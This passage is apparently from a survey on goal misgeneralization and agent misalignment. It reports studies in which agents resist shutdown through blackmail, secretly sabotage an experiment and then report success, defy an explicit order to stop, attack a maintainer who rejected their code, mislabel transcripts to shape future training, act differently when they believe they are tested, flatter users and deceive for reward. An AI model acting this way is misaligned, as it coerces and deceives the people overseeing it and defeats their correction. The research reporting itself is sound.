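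The evidence is much clearer for another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often still went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. Of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, they found 11 whose activity tracked the cheese's position.

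They also tested whether the network used these channels. In 200 mazes, at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single value out of 32,768 to a high number often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

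The mouse therefore represented the cheese and often pursued it. It reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, and was more likely to reach it when the cheese was close to where the routes diverged. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

The difference between the two games may come from their training levels. The cheese moved around within a small region, so the mouse had to locate it to earn the reward. The CoinRun agent could earn its reward without distinguishing the coin from the wall beside it. If that is right, a missing concept may explain some of the CoinRun failure, but it can't explain the mouse's trips to the corner.

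### Why a better predictive model may not help

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that an agent with the wrong goal may do more harm as its predictions improve. They consider an agent that, like the cleaning robot, plans by predicting where its actions will lead. It uses a learned *transition model*, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), to predict the next state, and a learned *reward model*, p(rₜ | sₜ), to predict how much reward each state brings. It then picks the plan with the most predicted reward.

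Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned that reaching the right-hand end of a level is rewarded. With a poor transition model, the agent misjudges its jumps and falls into pits. With a more accurate one, it makes the jumps and reaches the wrong place every time, so it is more competent but shows misaligned behaviour more often.

The extra skill could do harm, but how much depends on how far the two goals conflict. In CoinRun they hardly do, since many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues' skilled agent collected slightly more coins than the program that blundered to the right. The goals conflict much more for the agent that followed a player with the wrong order. Because it followed well, it got a large negative score, whereas Shah and colleagues point out that standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

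The CoinRun agent also has no separate transition model to improve. But the mouse illustrates the same point, because it had accurate information about where the cheese was and still often went to the corner.

### Keys, chests and ladders

Langosco and colleagues found a related failure in a game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test levels the ratio was reversed, which made half the keys useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys.

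In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is its reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. Holding a key gives no reward itself, but it has a high value when there are chests left to open.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that confusing means with ends even slightly can be disastrous. Their example has three states. The waiting state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the means state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the waiting state.

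Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, and suppose a flawed reward function wrongly gives the means a reward of 5. An agent that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. Over those 102 steps it earns a true reward of 99 and a flawed reward of 105.

| Policy | True reward per step | Flawed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
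| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the flawed reward will stay at the means for ever, which is the worst possible outcome by the true reward.

The theorem covers any flawed reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V. Up to scale and an additive constant, r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV, where β is the weight on V. If β stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the best policy for r̂ is to stay at the means whenever M is large enough and ε is small enough.

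Marklund and colleagues proved this only for the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the states with a high reward are hard to revisit and some states with a low reward but a high value are easy to revisit. They describe an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function based on human feedback. To complete the level, it had to climb a ladder and fetch a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

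Such a reward function can easily arise from human feedback. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. In practice, people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people do this and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, given enough data.

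The theorem doesn't fully explain the keys, because it concerns a flawed reward, whereas the agent in the maze had a correct reward and learned to collect keys during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. The ordinary keys run out, so collecting them wastes only a limited amount of time. The keys on display are more like the ladder, because the agent could keep trying to reach them until the episode ended.

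*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Cape Town about an agent that plays Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make their own. Heist normally requires the player to collect up to three keys, in a fixed order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a test maze with no locks, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. The agent did represent the relevant distinctions, since a simple readout of its activity identified its current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. Adding the same number to all the activity in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time.

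### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to train on some levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, but this figure doesn't hold for other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% when the proxy was a corner of the maze or the collection of keys, but only 1% when it was a dish that usually had the cheese on it.

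Their first theorem explains why a small share may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score on a level is at most 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it may accept this agent's policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since whether it does also depends on the learner's inductive bias.

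Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore recommend training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training will concentrate on those. If the agent's regret is at most ε on every possible level, its average regret can't exceed ε on any mixture of levels it meets later.

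In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, but it was given the best possible score on each level. Without those scores, it had to rely on the highest score the agent had ever achieved. On levels with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the method underestimated its regret. In the keys-and-chests maze, this version did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels and some way of finding or generating them.

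The timing of the variety may matter. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, the first object's features still attracted the agents, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new features. The experiments didn't include a moved coin, but they suggest that correcting an agent late may leave part of its old goal in place.

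### Choosing between possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve CoinRun without giving the agent any reward on levels with a moved coin. Their method, called ACE, lets the agent explore 50 such levels and compares what the agent sees there with the situations that did and didn't earn a reward in training. It uses the comparison to produce several possible goals that the reward could have been for. The two it produced in CoinRun corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

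One version of the agent pursued the average of the two guesses about the reward and collected the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. For another version, a person looked at a typical image for each guess and picked the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on its estimate of that reward and collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall.

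Those 100,000 steps are one two-thousandth of the original training. By Shah and colleagues' standard, this suggests that the standard agent was already capable of pursuing the coin, although the extra training may also have taught it to recognise coins. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and the evidence comes from a single game. The method also works only if one of the guesses is right and a person can recognise it from a picture, which is easy with a coin but would be much harder with a concept that people lack.

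### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise the mouse in the cheese maze, but they didn't test the method on CoinRun. Two-thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 a description of the task and examples of the mouse's behaviour and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's response included the problem that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

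The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there. GPT-4 compared pairs of these runs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. GPT-4 was a useful supervisor even though it couldn't solve the mazes itself.

They repeated the experiment with ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The method improved the mouse's test score for seven sizes and made no difference for the other three. It didn't help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place. GPT-4's preferences could penalise a mouse for going to the corner while the cheese was elsewhere, but that never happened in those training mazes, so the same policy was still best for both a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner.

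## Language-model agents whose goals or limits change during a task

Unlike the CoinRun agent, an agent built on a language model receives its goal in words, so people can replace the goal or add a limit while the agent is working. Researchers have mostly used simulated workplaces to test whether language-model agents comply with these changes.

### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, growth forecasts and news. It could use tools to look up companies' emissions and to buy and sell stocks. The fast-growing stocks belonged to polluting companies, so the agent couldn't pursue profit and low emissions at once.

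In the goal-switching version, the agent's final goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise returns until the fund managed $5 billion. It then had to put its whole budget into low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before it starts, explained all this. The agent had to recognise when to switch without being told, by looking up the size of the fund and noticing that it had passed $5 billion. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it.

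They compared each agent with a baseline agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. Let φ be the share of the available budget that an agent invests in low-emission stocks, and ψ the share of its final portfolio that is still in polluting ones. With *e* for the switching agent and *b* for the baseline:

- drift through action = φ_b − φ_e
- drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

Scores range from 0 to 1, with negative results counted as 0. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks and the switching agent invests 60%, the drift through action is 0.2. An agent that buys only low-emission stocks but never sells its old holdings has no drift through action but a lot through inaction.

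The study tested four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in any of its 240 goal-switching runs, even when the first phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of just 16 quarters. All the models drifted more after longer first phases, and more through inaction than through action. Models also drifted more under pressure, such as emails from pension funds complaining about poor returns.

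Pressure also caused agents to drift when their assigned goal had not been switched. When the prompt simply told an agent to maximise profit, messages about the environment produced drift through action of 0.51 to 0.93. A firmer prompt telling the agent to ignore emissions completely reduced this drift significantly.

### Why an old goal might persist

An agent may still hold polluting stocks after the switch for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. It may have missed the change, noticed it but kept to its old goal, or understood the new instruction differently from the person who wrote it.

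| Explanation | What the agent states as its current goal | What should correct its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the change | The old goal | A reminder just before it acts |
| It kept its old goal | The new goal, unless it is hiding the conflict | A change in its motives or in what it expects to happen |
| It understood the instruction differently | The new goal, but with a different idea of what counts as meeting it | Spelling out the disputed case |

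An agent may also be bad at the new task, so these experiments need to compare it with agents that had the final goal from the start.

Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal at the end of runs that combined a goal switch with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the final one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini seems to have missed the change or lost track of it. This isn't conclusive, because a model may reread its trades and describe what it has been doing rather than its goal.

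After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku without pressure bought almost only stocks that fit the new goal, so it had registered the change. But the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of the old stocks it kept, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to sell them.

The researchers also tested why agents keep pursuing an old goal. When they replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were partly imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that continues a pattern like this keeps pursuing the old goal without preferring it.

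### Newer models in the same test

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025, but reversed the order of the goals so that the agent pursued low emissions first and profit afterwards. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the new goal but didn't fully act on it.

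The results were worse when a newer model replaced GPT-4o mini ten quarters after GPT-4o mini should have switched goals. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently got rid of the drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the other models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones.

These agents must have noticed the change, since they spent the new money correctly. They might have thought that the new goal applied only to new money. In a related test, newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had let drift under pressure. The results support this explanation for GPT-5-mini, which corrected the portfolio consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The wording made little difference to most of the other models. The goal-switching test already used the explicit wording, so ambiguity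 is a poor explanation for the drift in that test.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal after 15 quarters by editing the system prompt, without announcing the change in a message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering all switched to the new goal. The researchers couldn't tell whether the two models that failed had missed the edit or had registered it but still followed the earlier conversation. Announcing the change would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

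The drift depended on the task. Agents also ordered patients in a simulated emergency room, where they were prompted to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Agents that inherited a badly ordered queue mostly corrected it, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### Users who revise their requests

Goals also change in ordinary conversations, when people correct themselves. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks such as coding, arithmetic and database queries into conversations in which a simulated user revises the request, for example by replacing a value or withdrawing a condition. They included a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade.

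Eight recent models attempted 125 tasks. They fully solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when the final request came in a single message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to work out that request from the conversations with the most revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, and GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%. The length of the conversations wasn't the main problem. In a control with just as many turns but no revisions, the average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message and far above the 0.47 for the conversations with revisions.

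Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from missing the changes. They gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, an exact list of the current requirements just before it answered, and left the earlier conversation in place. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, compared with 0.778 for a single message, so the reminder closed about 44% of the gap. Missing the changes explains that part, but the rest must have another cause, such as old requests that still influence the answer or errors unrelated to any goal.

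Some agents registered a revision but applied it to the wrong thing. When filling in the fields of a software command, they often put the new value in the wrong field. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls this "binding drift" and distinguishes it from abandoning a goal. In a puzzle-game experiment, removing the component that stored the agent's plan raised the rate of abandonment from 0 to 1, while binding errors stayed at 0. But without that component, the agent never saw the plan Arjmandi scored it against, and no version of the agent completed a level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that have read a change of goal.

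### Blackmail after a change of direction

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent pursues its own aim against the wishes of the people it works for. In the best-known scenario, the agent had the goal of serving American interests. It learned from company emails that new leaders had chosen a different direction, that it was about to be wiped, and that Kyle, the employee responsible for the wipe, was having an affair.

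Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement, so these rates don't measure how often agents would resort to blackmail in ordinary work. The scenario also combined a conflict of goals with a threat to the agent, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

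The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the change but kept the old goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model acknowledges that its plan could count as blackmail, but writes that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests. After further training, a model in the same scenario considers blackmail and rejects it, writing that the new leaders have a right to different priorities. Both models describe the same situation, so a missing fact can't explain why only one chose blackmail. However, written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its decision.

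Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model defended its goal partly because of its picture of how AIs behave.

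Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. Anthropic has used these methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the tests.

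### Beliefs about what is real

Claude Opus 4 often wrote down whether it thought the blackmail scenario was real. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it judged the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it judged the situation a test. The difference suggests that the model's belief affected its behaviour, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control the belief themselves, so something else, such as more cautious reasoning in some runs, could have affected both the belief and the behaviour.

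Anthropic later suppressed the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that represented being in a test, as thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes. This modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on others. The belief that it is being tested thus seems to have some influence on a model's behaviour, though these results, from a different model and different tests, suggest a smaller influence than the gap between 55% and 6.5% does.

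The evidence is clearer for another kind of belief, a model's expectation of what its answer will cause. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. The right label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. It did so 3.3% of the time when told that the "compliant" label would have that effect. Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have influenced the label.

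Some of the models also interpreted the question in a way that suited them, counting a refusal as compliance with higher rules. When Lynch and colleagues ruled out this reading with a stricter definition, Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to answer. A different understanding of the question therefore explains only part of the behaviour, since most of the resistance remained. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the transcripts involved topics that Claude models often treat as morally important.

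Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

### Limits that agents knowingly broke

In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues also tested models from several companies in longer simulations. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader restricted the agent's posting rights and told it the decision was final. In one run, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and restart it. The agent secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success, then admitted what it had done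 when the leader asked direct questions. An agent that had missed the decision, or thought it allowed changes, would have had no reason to hide them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in another 8. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only 1 of their combined 220 runs, but open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce bad behaviour and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures aren't a fair ranking of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no sign of the pattern seen in Claude Opus 4. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

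Another simulation included an explicit order to stop. GPT-5.5 was working on a company founder's laptop when it found evidence that he was misleading investors. In one run it passed information to a lawyer, and the founder told it to take no further action. Later, while he was away, it warned the investors anyway. The agent's motive was ethical, but under OpenAI's rules, its models should refuse to help in such a case and must not act as enforcers.

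A similar conflict has happened outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The attack was a response to the rejection, so the agent had clearly registered it. This behaviour is consistent with the agent keeping its earlier goal of getting the code accepted, although we can't tell from one incident whether that goal came from its owner's instructions or developed during the work.

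### Robots with two vocabularies

A system can also break a limit that its language model has interpreted correctly. Many commercial robots use a large language model to interpret what people say and a smaller execution model to turn the language model's output into movements. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four such robots in 133,400 trials and examined how some of them translate words into actions.

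Huang and colleagues compare what the user intends with how the large model and the execution model each interpret it. A robot works properly when all three match. In what they call *translation misalignment*, the large model interprets the user's intention correctly but the execution model does not. For example, when someone asked a robot to make a movement that was too large, the large model reduced it to a safe size. When the same movement appeared in code that someone had asked for, the large model correctly treated it as text, but the execution model recognised the name of an action in the text and carried it out at full size. In another case, a harmless request for code made a humanoid robot throw a real punch.

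This is an ontology mismatch inside a single machine, and the clearest case here of a limit that means different things to different parts of a system. The large model distinguishes between writing about a punch and ordering one. The execution model has only a fixed list of actions, which it may detect by matching patterns in the text, so it can't make that distinction. The execution model isn't pursuing an old goal, and reminding the large model of the safety limit wouldn't help, because that model had already applied the limit correctly to everything it treated as a command.

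Huang and colleagues found other failures in which the large model itself was wrong (I_U ≠ I_L). Sometimes the model took a user's mere mention of a place as a request to go there. The researchers were searching for inputs that cause unwanted movements, and on one robot they found ways to trigger 94% of the available actions. That figure is the share of actions that are vulnerable, not how often the robot misbehaves in normal use.

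Agents that work only with software can misunderstand limits for a simpler reason: nobody has written the limits down. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) define an action as staying within its limits if it uses only authority that the user granted. They argue that a description of this authority is usually missing from the text an agent reads. An agent that needs one folder may therefore choose a tool with access to the whole account, especially if that tool requires fewer details. In one study they cite, agents used no more authority than necessary in under 15% of requests.

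Li and Zhao conclude that training can't teach agents to respect such limits and that software outside the model has to enforce them. Their argument is strongest for limits that users leave unstated. It doesn't explain why an agent would sabotage an experiment after reading that the decision was final, or keep stocks it had been instructed to sell. Outside enforcement could still block some of those actions, regardless of what the agent understood.

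## An assistant that cannot tell approval from correctness

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, which is called *sycophancy*. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Epistemic Traps* that the cause may be a gap in the assistant's model of the people who rate it. In their mathematical model, an assistant that treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale can go on flattering users even when honesty would earn it more approval.

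### One dial for two chances

Suppose a user says something false. The assistant can agree (S, for sycophantic) or correct the user (H, for honest), and the user then approves or disapproves. The assistant's goal is approval. Let p(S) and p(H) be the true probabilities of approval after S and H.

The assistant doesn't know these probabilities. Its world model has a single adjustable number, θ, and predicts approval with probability θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. Raising θ therefore makes agreeing look better and correcting look worse by the same amount.

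The model's two predictions always add up to 1, so no setting can match true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Economists call such a model *misspecified*, meaning that none of the candidate models available to the agent matches the true process. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys what happens when agents learn and act using such models.

The assistant picks the setting that best fits its experience. Let π(S) be the share of its answers that agree with the user, and π(H) the share that correct the user. Two kinds of event favour a high setting: approval after agreeing and disapproval after correcting. Together they make up a share w of all interactions, where w = π(S)·p(S) + π(H)·(1 − p(H)). The world model gives each of these events probability θ and every other event probability 1 − θ. Over a long history, the average log probability it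 gives to what actually happened is

w ln θ + (1 − w) ln(1 − θ)

This is highest when w/θ = (1 − w)/(1 − θ), which means θ = w. The assistant therefore settles on

θ* = π(S)·p(S) + π(H)·(1 − p(H))

Xu and colleagues reach the same formula by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the truth. The assistant then agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and corrects the user if it is below.

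Now let p(S) be 0.6 and p(H) be 0.8, so that honesty earns more approval. An assistant that starts by always agreeing reaches θ* = 0.6. It expects approval 60% of the time for agreeing and 40% for correcting, so it keeps agreeing. An assistant that starts by always correcting reaches θ* = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. It expects 80% for correcting and 20% for agreeing, so it stays honest. The dividing line is the share of agreement at which θ* equals 0.5:

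(p(H) − 0.5) / (p(S) + p(H) − 1) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

An assistant that agrees more than 75% of the time will move towards always agreeing, and one that agrees less often will move towards honesty.

An assistant with a correct model has a separate number for each answer. Once it has learned 0.6 and 0.8, it chooses the honest answer wherever it started. Correcting the world model changes the behaviour while the goal and the feedback stay the same, so in this example the world model causes the sycophancy.

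A correct model doesn't always help, though. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that agreeing gets approval 80% of the time and correcting gets it 60% of the time, a one-dial assistant that starts honest will stay honest (θ* = 0.4), but an assistant with a correct model will switch to flattery.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The assistant that always agrees expects approval 60% of the time and gets it 60% of the time. Its belief about corrections is wrong, but it never makes any, so it never finds out. This stable state is called a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it doesn't take.

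An agent with a separate number for each answer could get stuck in the same way if it never corrected users, but it could recover by experimenting. Suppose designers force the assistant to correct users in 10% of its answers. A two-number assistant will soon learn that corrections get more approval. For the one-dial assistant, θ* = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. It still predicts approval for only 44% of its corrections, although it now observes approval for 80%, so it agrees whenever it is free to choose.

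The assistant's belief now conflicts with the data, but no other setting of the dial would fit better. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced a broader concept that covers such beliefs in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief fits the resulting data as well as any belief it can hold. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the fit need not be perfect. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), in many learning problems an agent that doesn't plan ahead can settle only on an action that belongs to such an equilibrium.

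More natural kinds of experimenting can fail too. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of its candidate models at random, in proportion to its confidence in each, and acts as if that model were true. The agent had two candidate models, which recommended different actions and could both be wrong. When each model fitted the data from its own recommended action better than the other model did, the agent eventually settled permanently on one of them by chance, and this could be the one that recommended the worse action.

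An agent may keep a model that doesn't distinguish approval from correctness even when it has a better one to compare it with. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) shows that a wrong model can persist against every possible competitor if the agent settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, because the wrong model then predicts everything the agent sees.

### Four regions of behaviour

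The long-run behaviour of Xu and colleagues' assistant depends on whether each probability is above or below 0.5.

| Approval for agreeing, p(S) | Approval for correcting, p(H) | One-dial assistant | Assistant with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Corrects | Corrects |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Keeps to whichever it mostly did at first | Picks the answer with more approval |
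| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Switches back and forth | Picks the answer with more approval |

The assistant switches between agreeing and correcting because each behaviour produces evidence that favours the other. For example, if p(S) = 0.3 and p(H) = 0.4, an assistant that has been agreeing reaches θ* = 0.3 and concludes that corrections must be popular. After a period of corrections, it reaches θ* = 0.6 and concludes the opposite.

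An assistant with a correct model will be honest as long as honesty earns more approval than agreement. An assistant that cannot tell approval from correctness is sure to be honest only if p(H) is above 0.5 and p(S) is below 0.5, so its designers would have to make honesty popular and flattery unpopular. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth.

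### Deception and the range of possible beliefs

For strategic deception, Xu and colleagues use a different model. The agent can act honestly for a certain payoff of 10, or deceive, which brings 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. The agent knows the payoffs but has to estimate the risk of being caught. Deception and honesty are equally good when that risk is

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

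The agent's world model only allows estimates of the risk of being caught within a fixed range. Suppose the range is 0 to 0.1 and the true risk is 0.9. However often the agent is caught, its estimate can't rise above 0.1, so it expects to gain 80 per attempt on average when it actually loses 80.

If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent deceives whatever the true risk is, and if it all lies above 0.45, the agent stays honest even where deception would carry no risk. Honesty is fragile when the range includes values on both sides. An honest agent never observes the risk of deception, so nothing in its experience rules out an estimate below 0.45. If it acts on such an estimate and the true risk is high, it will learn that the estimate was too low. Honesty can be fragile even when the agent's model isn't wrong, because the true risk may lie within the range.

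### Experiments on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They included the model's last ten choices and the resulting scores in each prompt, instead of training the model, and treated this history as a stand-in for the agent's beliefs.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made false statements, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose AGREE or CORRECT. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 was p(S) if it agreed and p(H) if it corrected the user. The researchers prompted it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history for what earned a reward. They tested a 10 × 10 grid of values for p(S) and p(H), with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behaviour over the last fifth of each run.

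The results broadly matched the four regions. The median rate of agreement was near zero for every model when only honesty usually earned a reward, and the models agreed almost all the time when only agreement usually did. Behaviour varied much more between runs when both answers usually earned a reward, and the models switched most often when neither did.

However, a rule that repeats an answer after a 1 and switches after a 0 would produce much of this pattern without a world model. If both answers earn a 1 with probability 0.8, the rule gives the same answer five times in a row on average. When that probability is 0.2, it switches after four answers out of five. Language models are also known to explore too little in such tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) lists greediness and a bias towards frequent actions among their common failures, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes the models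 as exploiting known rewards at the expense of exploration. An assistant could therefore get stuck on agreement simply because it had hardly tried anything else.

A better test would be to ask the models how often each answer will be approved. Suppose a history contains equal numbers of agreements and corrections, and 60% of the agreements and 80% of the corrections were approved. A one-dial assistant would predict 40% approval for agreeing and 60% for correcting, whereas one with a separate number for each answer would predict 60% and 80%. Xu and colleagues recorded only the models' choices, which can't distinguish the two assistants because both would correct the user.

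In the deception experiment, the models chose between exploiting a security system and reporting honestly, with the payoffs given above. The researchers tested 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, again with ten runs of 50 steps each. "Overconfident" agents attacked nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. "Pessimistic" agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. "Conflicted" agents attacked less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

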